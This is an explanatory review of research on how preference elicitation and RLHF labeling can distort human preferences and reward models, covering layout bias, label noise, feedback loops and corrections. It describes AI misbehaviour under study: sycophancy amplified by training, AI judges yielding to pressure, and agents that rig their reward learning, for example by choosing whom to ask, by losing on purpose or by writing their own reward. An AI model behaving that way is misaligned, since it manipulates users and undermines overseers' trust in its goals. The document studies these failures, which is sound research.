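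The researchers did none of these things. They also taught all participants the point values and paid them a flat fee, so nobody gained anything by scoring well. Participants could understand the game's values perfectly without caring about them, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether such training would change what a person cares about.

The researchers also examined whether they had taught some groups the scoring better than others. They reasoned that a group that understood the scoring better would fit every model best. No group did so in the three main experiments, but in the version with tunnels, the group that saw the question about which path people would prefer to start with fit every model best.

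The researchers also excluded people who failed a test of the rules, but people took this test after the comparisons, when the training could already have affected their scores. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group. The numbers are small, but learning to calculate regret may have helped people understand the game.

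The best evidence for the researchers' claim that people kept a view of their own comes from a survey question about how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.2 among people who had learned to judge by points so far and 6.3 among those who had learned to judge by the best possible final score. The first group had followed its rule in about three-quarters of its choices despite being lukewarm about it. This suggests that people did keep their own view, but it also means that many of their answers may not have expressed it.

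### Assistants that help people work out what they want

Saracay and colleagues' model sorts a product's features by what a user needs to learn before she can have a preference. Most shoppers can name a price limit when asked, but some need to see several sweaters before they know which neckline they like, or to hear how two fabrics differ before they can choose. The sorting varies from person to person. Of the ten features in the sweater study, only gender fell into the same category for all 25 people.

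People in that study usually stated a preference after seeing examples or an explanation. But the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so the count may include answers people wrote just to move on.

The researchers also built a benchmark for AI models in which an assistant talks with a simulated shopper for up to five turns and then recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. Each simulated shopper is based on a real customer, and the correct pick is an item that the customer bought or rated highly. None of the five models tested scored above 56% in clothing, films or books. They generally did much better when they had the shopper's full preferences from the start. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, averaged 94% with full information and 28% without it. All the models asked questions and showed examples, but none regularly explained technical features. Today's leading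 models are newer than all five and may do better.

The benchmark assumes that each shopper has a fixed target item and prefers whatever features that item has. If the target is a wool sweater, any explanation of fabrics, however slanted, will lead her to want wool. She can learn too little about what she wants, but she can't come to want the wrong thing, so the benchmark counts every new preference as learning and can't detect distortion. A real shopper who saw only V-necks might come to want one and be grateful for the help.

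In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) train a model to uncover preferences that already exist. They take a written profile of a film viewer's tastes, delete one piece at a time, and train the model to ask questions that would recover the missing pieces. A simulated viewer answers from the full profile, or says "I don't know" if the profile has no answer. In this setup, a question can't create a preference. It also can't make the viewer less careful, the way the clarifying questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment did.

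Real users can respond in ways that neither simulation allows. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that has a language model produce many versions of a text, finds the main ways they differ, and turns these into sliders for qualities such as warmth. Sixteen writers found the tool less demanding than typing instructions and valued the sliders. Fifteen of them said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes themselves.

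The sliders may have helped writers notice things they already cared about, such as not sounding too deferential. They may also have led writers to care about whatever this model happened to vary in its drafts. Giving other writers sliders based on a different model's drafts would help show which effect occurred. If writers ended up with similar texts from different sliders, the tool would probably be helping them express their own taste.

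### Time to think

Another way to help people form a preference is to give them time and information before they answer. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of the public and then bring participants together, often for a weekend. Participants read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts before they answer the survey again. Some of these polls also survey a similar group who don't attend. If both groups answer both surveys, researchers can separate the effect of the event from the effects of news between the surveys and of having answered the questions before.

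The comparison measures the effect of the whole event, so it can't show whether people changed their minds because of the facts, the arguments or the other people there. Members of a discussion group may simply move toward one another, as the bidders did in Ariely and colleagues' auctions. Researchers can check for this by comparing groups that read the same briefing. Separate groups should tend to move toward similar views if the arguments are changing people's minds. If each group settles on a view of its own, its members are probably influencing one another.

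More thought doesn't always help, either. Zaller and Feldman's respondents were no more consistent overall after discussing an issue, and the students who wrote down reasons for liking a jam agreed less with the experts than other students did.

A developer could run a similar trial with raters. A random half would spend an hour learning how blunt and gentle feedback affect people, while the other half spent an hour on an unrelated subject. Both halves would then rate the same new answers, and the difference between their ratings would be the effect of the session. The developer would still have to decide whether the session had informed the raters or indoctrinated them.

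### Help or distortion

One argument for shaping preferences is that every question supplies some context. A person asked "Which path do you prefer?" has to guess what kind of preference the researcher means, and she may guess badly. If she has no settled view, a designer who doesn't help her form one leaves the result to chance. Criteria drift can also be a sign that people are learning what matters to them. Someone may be glad to have a preference she formed with help, and that preference is still her own.

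The opposing worry is that shaping fits people to the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that even with a perfect description of how people choose, researchers might want people to choose differently so that the algorithm is easier to run or needs less data. Partial return is the most common assumption in this field about how people choose, but in the study's control groups it described people's choices less well than regret did. Training people to use partial return made them better suited to the algorithm but moved them away from their own way of judging.

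Asking people to judge by a chosen criterion can be reasonable if the developer remembers what the answers mean. A skating judge can honestly give one skater the highest score for technique while preferring another's performance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that judging by partial return and judging by regret give different information. Someone judging by partial return would rate winning a lottery above losing it, while someone judging by regret would consider buying the ticket a mistake. The answers become misleading when a developer treats either judgment as what people want overall.

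Several tests could help distinguish help from distortion.

| Test | Expected result if the method helped | Expected result if it distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again a month later, without the examples or training | People keep the view | People drift back toward the views of those who had no help |
| Show different groups different, equally fair examples | The groups reach similar views | Each group's view follows its examples |
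| Explain the method and ask people whether they stand by their view | Most people do | Many people withdraw it |
| Let people live with their choice, alongside others who had no help | They are more satisfied than the others | They are no more satisfied, or less |

A lasting change in people's views is, by itself, weak evidence that a method helped them. Participants in a study by Strandberg and colleagues accepted false answers as their own and still leaned toward them a week later.

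Showing different groups different examples is more informative. Suppose 70% of shoppers who see one set of sweaters want a V-neck, compared with 45% of those who see another. If the researchers assigned the sets at random and the gap isn't due to chance, at least 25% of shoppers would give a different answer depending on which set they saw. The true share could be higher, because any shoppers whose answers change in the opposite direction make the gap smaller.

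In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, telling people about the writing assistant's bias did not undo its effect, so explaining the method may not be enough. A better version of the test would show people the examples the other group saw and let them choose again.

The driving experiments' survey question about agreement comes closest to this test. The other tests would be easy to add to such studies. For instance, Saracay and colleagues could have shown half of their participants a different set of sweaters and written to everyone a month later.

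A preference could also pass most of these tests and still depend on the method. Two groups might see different but equally fair examples, form different views, and stand by them a month later after seeing both sets. Neither group would necessarily be mistaken, and there may be no earlier preference to show which view is right. The developer would then in effect choose the preference by choosing the examples, and would need some other reason for picking them, such as how closely they resemble what users will encounter.

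## Training experiments with distorted labels

If a rating page nudges people toward one kind of answer, a chatbot trained on their choices will learn to favor that kind too. Suppose raters are indifferent between gentle and blunt answers, but gentle answers tend to be longer and the page's layout makes long answers look better. If the layout adds 0.4 to the gentle answer's score in the Bradley–Terry formula, gentle answers win $\sigma(0.4)$, or about 60%, of the comparisons.

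With a hundred labels, the 95% interval for the gentle style's share runs from about 50% to 70%, so a developer can't rule out that raters have no preference. With ten thousand labels, it runs from about 59% to 61%, which makes the developer much more confident in a false conclusion.

Testing the reward model on new labels won't reveal the problem if raters give those labels on the same page. A model that always favors gentle answers predicts 60% of the new labels correctly, while a model that has correctly learned that raters are indifferent predicts at most 50%.

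Random errors do a different kind of damage. If chance reverses a share $e$ of the labels, an answer that would have won with probability $p$ instead wins with probability

$$p' = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

The table shows the difference in scores that a reward model would infer in each case.

| How much raters prefer the blunt answer | With 20% of labels reversed at random | With 0.4 added to the gentle answer |
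|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 2.6 |

Randomly reversing labels shrinks every difference but leaves the better-liked answer ahead, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The layout has little effect on the clearest preference, but it puts the less-liked answer ahead when the preference is weak.

Shared working conditions can also make raters' judgments correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide only as much information as 48 independent people. Nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF raters. If it is anywhere near 0.1, the interval of 59% to 61%, which is already centered on the wrong value, is also far too narrow.

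### Reward models trained on reversed labels

Wu, whose human raters missed most of the swaps in their own choices, also tested how much label error a reward model can tolerate. He took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels at random, and trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) reward models on them. He then tested both kinds of model on 8,552 comparisons with unaltered labels.

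One measure was accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the answer that people had picked. The other was the margin, the average gap between the two scores. DeBERTa's margin fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and Gemma's when about 33% were. DeBERTa's accuracy changed little until a large share of the labels were wrong.

| Labels reversed | Drop in DeBERTa's accuracy | Test pairs where its favorite changed |
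|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

This is roughly what the formula for random errors predicts. If a model fits the labels perfectly, a small difference in scores shrinks by half when 25% of the labels are wrong, and a difference of 3 shrinks by half when about 15% are wrong. The order of the answers, which is all that accuracy measures, should stay the same in both cases. Gemma held up better than the formula predicts, perhaps because it didn't fit the labels exactly after one pass through the data.

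Wu stresses that a developer watching accuracy would miss the damage. But stable accuracy is also reassuring, because it means the model still ranks most answers as it did before. The last column slightly overstates the harm, because two models trained on the same labels but from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs.

Other experiments find that reward models tolerate random error well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 0.804 with 25% of labels randomized, 0.757 with 50%, and 0.532, close to chance, with all of them randomized. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their noise-free versions. Performance still followed the same trend, though the theory required more comparisons before the trend would appear.

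Which labels are wrong may matter more than how many. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two further ways. The models kept most of what they had learned when he reversed the pairs with the widest margins, but lost nearly all of it when he reversed the closest calls. In the second case, DeBERTa's choice changed on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong. If this holds up, it is bad news, because a layout or a suggested answer is most likely to sway a rater on close calls.

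The result is surprising, though. A pair with a clear favorite gives strong evidence about what people like, so reversing its label should mislead the model far more than reversing a near-tie. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn most from near-ties. Another team should repeat the experiment before developers rely on the result.

Wu also tested how the damaged reward models would affect a chatbot's answers. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt, a method called best-of-N selection. He graded the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. The undamaged model's selections scored 0.335 points higher than a random pick, although the grader was trained on the same labels and so was likely to score answers similarly. Selections by the model trained with half of its labels reversed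 were no better than a random pick.

That had to happen, because labels reversed half the time contain no information. The useless model also gave its picks higher scores as it chose from more answers, which is expected because the largest of 64 random numbers is usually larger than the largest of four. A developer who sees only those rising scores could easily mistake them for progress.

To simulate unstable preferences, Wu reversed labels either at random or according to how close the choice was. He didn't test the effects of how a question is asked, such as those of an anchor, a layout or a shifting standard. The random reversals show how well reward models withstand the errors in the middle column of the first table. His experiments don't test the errors in the last column, which push every rater toward the same kind of answer.

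### How a small bias grows

Training a chatbot on the reward model's scores can magnify a bias. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyze, a bias of $\Delta r$ in the difference between two scores multiplies the odds of the favored answer by

$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes gentle and blunt answers equally often. If $\lambda$ is 1, the layout's bonus of 0.4 raises the share of gentle answers to 60%, the same as in the labels. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, it raises the share to 98%. Even a layout that moves raters only from 50% to 53%, a bias of 0.12, would then give 77% gentle answers. Real training stops short of this ideal, so these figures show the direction better than the size.

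*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the same mechanism with a bias that already worries developers, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. The paper proves that training makes sycophantic answers more common exactly when they are overrepresented among the answers with the highest rewards. It also proves that if the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes raters' choices, and raters favor agreement over correction on average (measured in log-odds), the reward model will also give agreement higher rewards on average.

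To measure how often reward models favor sycophantic replies, researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made the chosen reply more likely to be sycophantic, while on the other questions it made sycophancy less likely.

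This is good evidence that optimization magnifies whatever bias the reward model has, but weaker evidence about where the bias came from. The reward models may have learned it from raters who liked agreement, or they may have been unable to identify the right answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. Developers could test this by having both the prompt's author and someone else rate the same replies.

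### AI judges told they chose the other answer

Developers can avoid tired or easily swayed raters by having an AI model compare the answers. Wu tested fifteen such judges on 200 pairs each. After a judge had picked an answer and explained why, Wu thanked it for preferring the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

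Unlike Wu's human raters, the judges could reread their first reply, because it was still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a letter, without reasons, four became much easier to fool, while six still caught nearly all of the false statements. DeepSeek-R1, one of the four, went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to 51.7%.

Social pressure worked far better. Wu correctly described the judge's choice, then said he thought the other answer was much better and asked the judge to reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable data, the median rate of switching was 91.4%. A judge may be right to reconsider when someone disagrees, but Wu always argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected, so a judge that switched this often was mostly repeating his stated opinion.

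Wu also reports that judges gave in more readily when their preference was weak. But he counted a preference as weak if it differed from the human label, and a judge can hold such a preference firmly.

These results matter less for an ordinary labeling pipeline, where nobody argues with the judge after its first reply. A developer can start a new conversation for each pair and keep any hint of a preferred answer out of the prompt. The models Wu tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also much less capable than today's best.

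A bigger obstacle to replacing human raters with an AI judge is that the judge learned its standards partly from human labels, so it may reproduce the layout effects in those labels. Using one judge for a million comparisons also applies the same biases to all of them. Its labels will be more consistent than people's, but that consistency isn't evidence that they reflect human preferences.

### Learners that can influence what they learn

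In the cases so far, the raters' preferences stayed fixed while something distorted the labels. A chatbot could also change what raters like and then train on their new preferences. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines this problem precisely for an agent that learns which reward function it should maximize while it is already acting to maximize it.

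A learning process is uninfluenceable if the world settles which reward function is right, and the agent's experience only helps it find out which world it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $h$ is everything the agent has done and seen, and $\mu$ is a possible world. The agent's actions affect $h$, but they don't appear in $P(R \mid \mu)$. A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, meaning that the agent's actions don't change the reward function it ends up with on average.

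In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if that is the child's goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if that is the goal.

| What the parents would say | Kind of process | What the child can do |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, though the child doesn't know what | Uninfluenceable | Only find out the answer |
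| Either thing, each parent independently with even odds | Unriggable but influenceable | Change the answer, but not the odds |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor, and the child knows it | Riggable | Choose the goal by choosing whom to ask |

In the last case the child asks the mother, because a banker's goal is easier to satisfy. The child would do so even if asking her lost it a point under both goals, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process is close to one that allows this kind of waste, in which an agent does worse by every goal it might adopt. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking either of them, so its goal stayed officially undecided, and it pursued the banker's money.

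A program can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for its own color to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals, so that it earns its reward if the other color wins. Either way, the odds are 50:50 that its goal will be a win for white, which makes the process unriggable. But the program gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

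The first row of the table resembles the theory of stored preferences. If a question helps create the preference, the process can be influenced. For example, suppose an assistant picks which sweaters to show a shopper and is rewarded when she gets what she wants. It might get the most reward by teaching her to want whatever is in stock.

Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to something the agent can't affect. An agent told to "maximize the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" has an incentive to write the reward itself. Changing the instruction to "maximize the reward that someone would have written if we had never turned you on" removes that incentive. For a chatbot, the equivalent goal would be to satisfy the preferences people would have had without using or rating it. However, this also excludes good influences, such as people learning to spot errors.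 The researchers add that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

Their agent plans ahead and accounts for how its actions affect what it learns. Ordinary RLHF is more shortsighted, since within each round the chatbot is trained only to score highly on the current reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that this shortsightedness can entrench errors in the reward model, because the chatbot exploits them and its answers then supply the data for the next reward model.

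They therefore added a term for the chatbot's influence on the next reward model. They tested the new method on a small language model, with another model standing in for human raters. A version that used the stand-in's true preferences when choosing answers beat ordinary training in 63.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, while a version that had to estimate the correction without those preferences won 54.6%.

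Looking ahead helps here because the raters' preferences never change, so the next round of labels should correct any error the chatbot exploits. If the chatbot's answers could also change what raters like, looking ahead might instead train it to change their preferences, which is what Armstrong and colleagues feared.

### Simulated loops

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the preferences move. In their model, a system generates several options, simulated users pick the ones they like, and the system trains on the picks. The users' tastes then shift toward what the system now produces:

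$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}_{t+1}$$

Here $w$ describes the users' taste, $\bar{\varphi}$ the average output, and $\beta$ how fast tastes adapt.

A system that trains only on users' picks can provably settle on any single kind of output, and a kind with a large enough early advantage takes over. If each round also includes enough data from a fixed outside source, the system always reaches the same end state, wherever it started.

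One experiment used an image generator and ten kinds of picture. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate in the same way when users initially preferred them. All ten kinds stayed close to equal shares when 90% of the training data came from a balanced collection.

Changing tastes had little to do with this takeover. The users wanted airplanes from the start, and $\beta$ was 0.01, so 20 rounds could move their taste at most 18% of the way toward the system's output. The balanced collection protected variety, but whoever chose the collection decided what that variety would be. It didn't make the system's output match users' preferences more closely, since they kept getting nine kinds of picture they hadn't asked for.

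The same selection rule shows how a training loop would affect the indifferent raters. Suppose the chatbot starts with equal numbers of gentle and blunt answers, raters choose between random pairs, and the chatbot trains only on the winners. If the layout gives gentle answers a bonus of 0.4, their share rises to 55% after one round and 89% after ten, although the raters' tastes haven't changed. If the developer then fixes the layout, indifferent raters choose each style equally often when a pair contains both, so the share stays at 89%. But if ten rounds of mostly gentle answers have given raters even a slight liking for them, the share keeps rising after the fix. The labels then accurately record a preference that the faulty layout helped create.

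People's choice of chatbot could produce another kind of loop. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and the other's was 90% Republicans. The copies then answered 12% to 41% of 160 new survey questions differently, depending on the type of model, and the differences leaned in the expected political direction in every run.

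The copies differed more when they received more feedback. With 10, 20 and 50 simulated users per question, a smaller model's two copies differed on 21%, 27% and 33% of questions. This resembles the narrowing interval in the first example, since more labels from a skewed audience describe that audience more precisely. When both copies' feedback came from the whole population instead, their differences fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. These last figures come from single runs.

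Törnberg and colleagues based the simulated opinions on real surveys and held them fixed, so their training experiments don't show people changing their minds. The researchers also simulated the rest of the loop, in which different models attract increasingly different users, although an earlier experiment had found that people's political identity predicted which chatbot they chose.

Training on labels can also remove the evidence that would correct them. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a cycle in which training amplifies whatever wins approval, and the features it crowds out become rarer in later training data. But it also found that models trained on two-year-old preferences still did better with people than the untrained version, so some of what the old labels captured had lasted, at least in a form general enough to be useful.

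No study here follows real raters through several rounds of labeling and training. The simulations show that feedback loops can amplify a bias under stated assumptions, but the researchers chose the rate at which people's tastes adapt to a chatbot rather than measuring it.

### What a correction needs

Statistical methods can remove some distortions, but only if the data contain a contrast that reveals them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that a common justification for the Bradley–Terry formula assumes raters' biases are independent draws from one distribution. A layout that biases all raters in the same direction violates that assumption.

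*BA-DPO* (2026) proves that methods that estimate each rater's bias can detect how raters differ but not the average bias across them. Suppose the layout adds 0.2 to the gentle answer for one rater, 0.4 for a second and 0.6 for a third. Comparing the raters shows that the third leans toward gentle answers by 0.4 more than the first. But the average push of 0.4 is indistinguishable from a real preference, and the trained model can learn it as one. Removing inconsistent raters, a step that flipped 18.6% of the harm labels in Ghafouri and colleagues' audit, cannot detect this average bias either.

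Unrecorded differences in rating conditions can also mislead developers. In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that standard methods combine preferences across these hidden conditions using a voting rule called the Borda count, which in effect counts wins and ignores how strong each preference is. Suppose raters are rushed in 55% of sessions and slightly prefer answer A in those, but strongly prefer answer B in the rest. If they always choose the answer they prefer, A wins 55% of the time and gets the higher score, although B is better liked on average. Their alternative method estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range can alert developers to missing information, but it can't show whether the rushed or calm sessions deserve more weight.

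Other corrections use outside information, so they are only as good as that information. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) corrects an AI judge's labels using a smaller set of human labels. In a simple version, the judge picks gentle answers 70% of the time overall. On the pairs that people also labeled, the judge picked the gentle answer 68% of the time and people picked it 60% of the time. Subtracting this 8-point gap from 70% gives a corrected figure of 62%. That is a fair estimate of what people would click, but the layout produced those clicks, and the raters are still indifferent between the answers.

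Researchers can fully check such methods only when they know the true reward. *ABC-Align* (2026) therefore includes an experiment on synthetic data, in which the researchers define the true reward and use an AI teacher that departs from it by a set amount.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't determine whether two answers are both good or both bad, or the scale on which scores and their spread are measured. Adding judgments of single answers against two fixed thresholds solves that problem, but a biased layout could distort those judgments too.

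| Correction | What it needs | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Random screen positions | Nothing from outside the task | A push tied to the answers, such as their length |
| Estimating each rater's bias | Raters whose biases differ | Any bias they share |
| Correcting AI labels with human ones | Undistorted human labels | Whatever distorted the human labels |
| Anchoring scores to thresholds | Undistorted judgments of single answers | Any bias in those judgments |
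| Penalizing agreement (Shapira and colleagues) | A reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs | Biases it wasn't built to detect |
| Mixing in fixed data (Wei and colleagues) | A source outside the loop | The slant of that source |

Randomizing the positions of the answers is easy and works well against position bias. If the answer on the left gets a bonus of 0.4, shuffling brings indifferent raters back to 50% and turns a true difference of 1 into 0.96. Wu's best methods for detecting reversed labels took more work because they compared reward models trained on the suspect labels with reward models trained on clean ones. One method used several models of each kind, and another used one of each.

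A developer can test whether the layout affects people's choices by showing the same pairs on two different pages. About 385 people per page, each judging one pair, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% on one page and 50% on the other. Such a difference would show that the layout matters, but the developer would still have to decide which page is fairer. If rating has changed what people like, the developer has to compare the raters with people who haven't done the rating.
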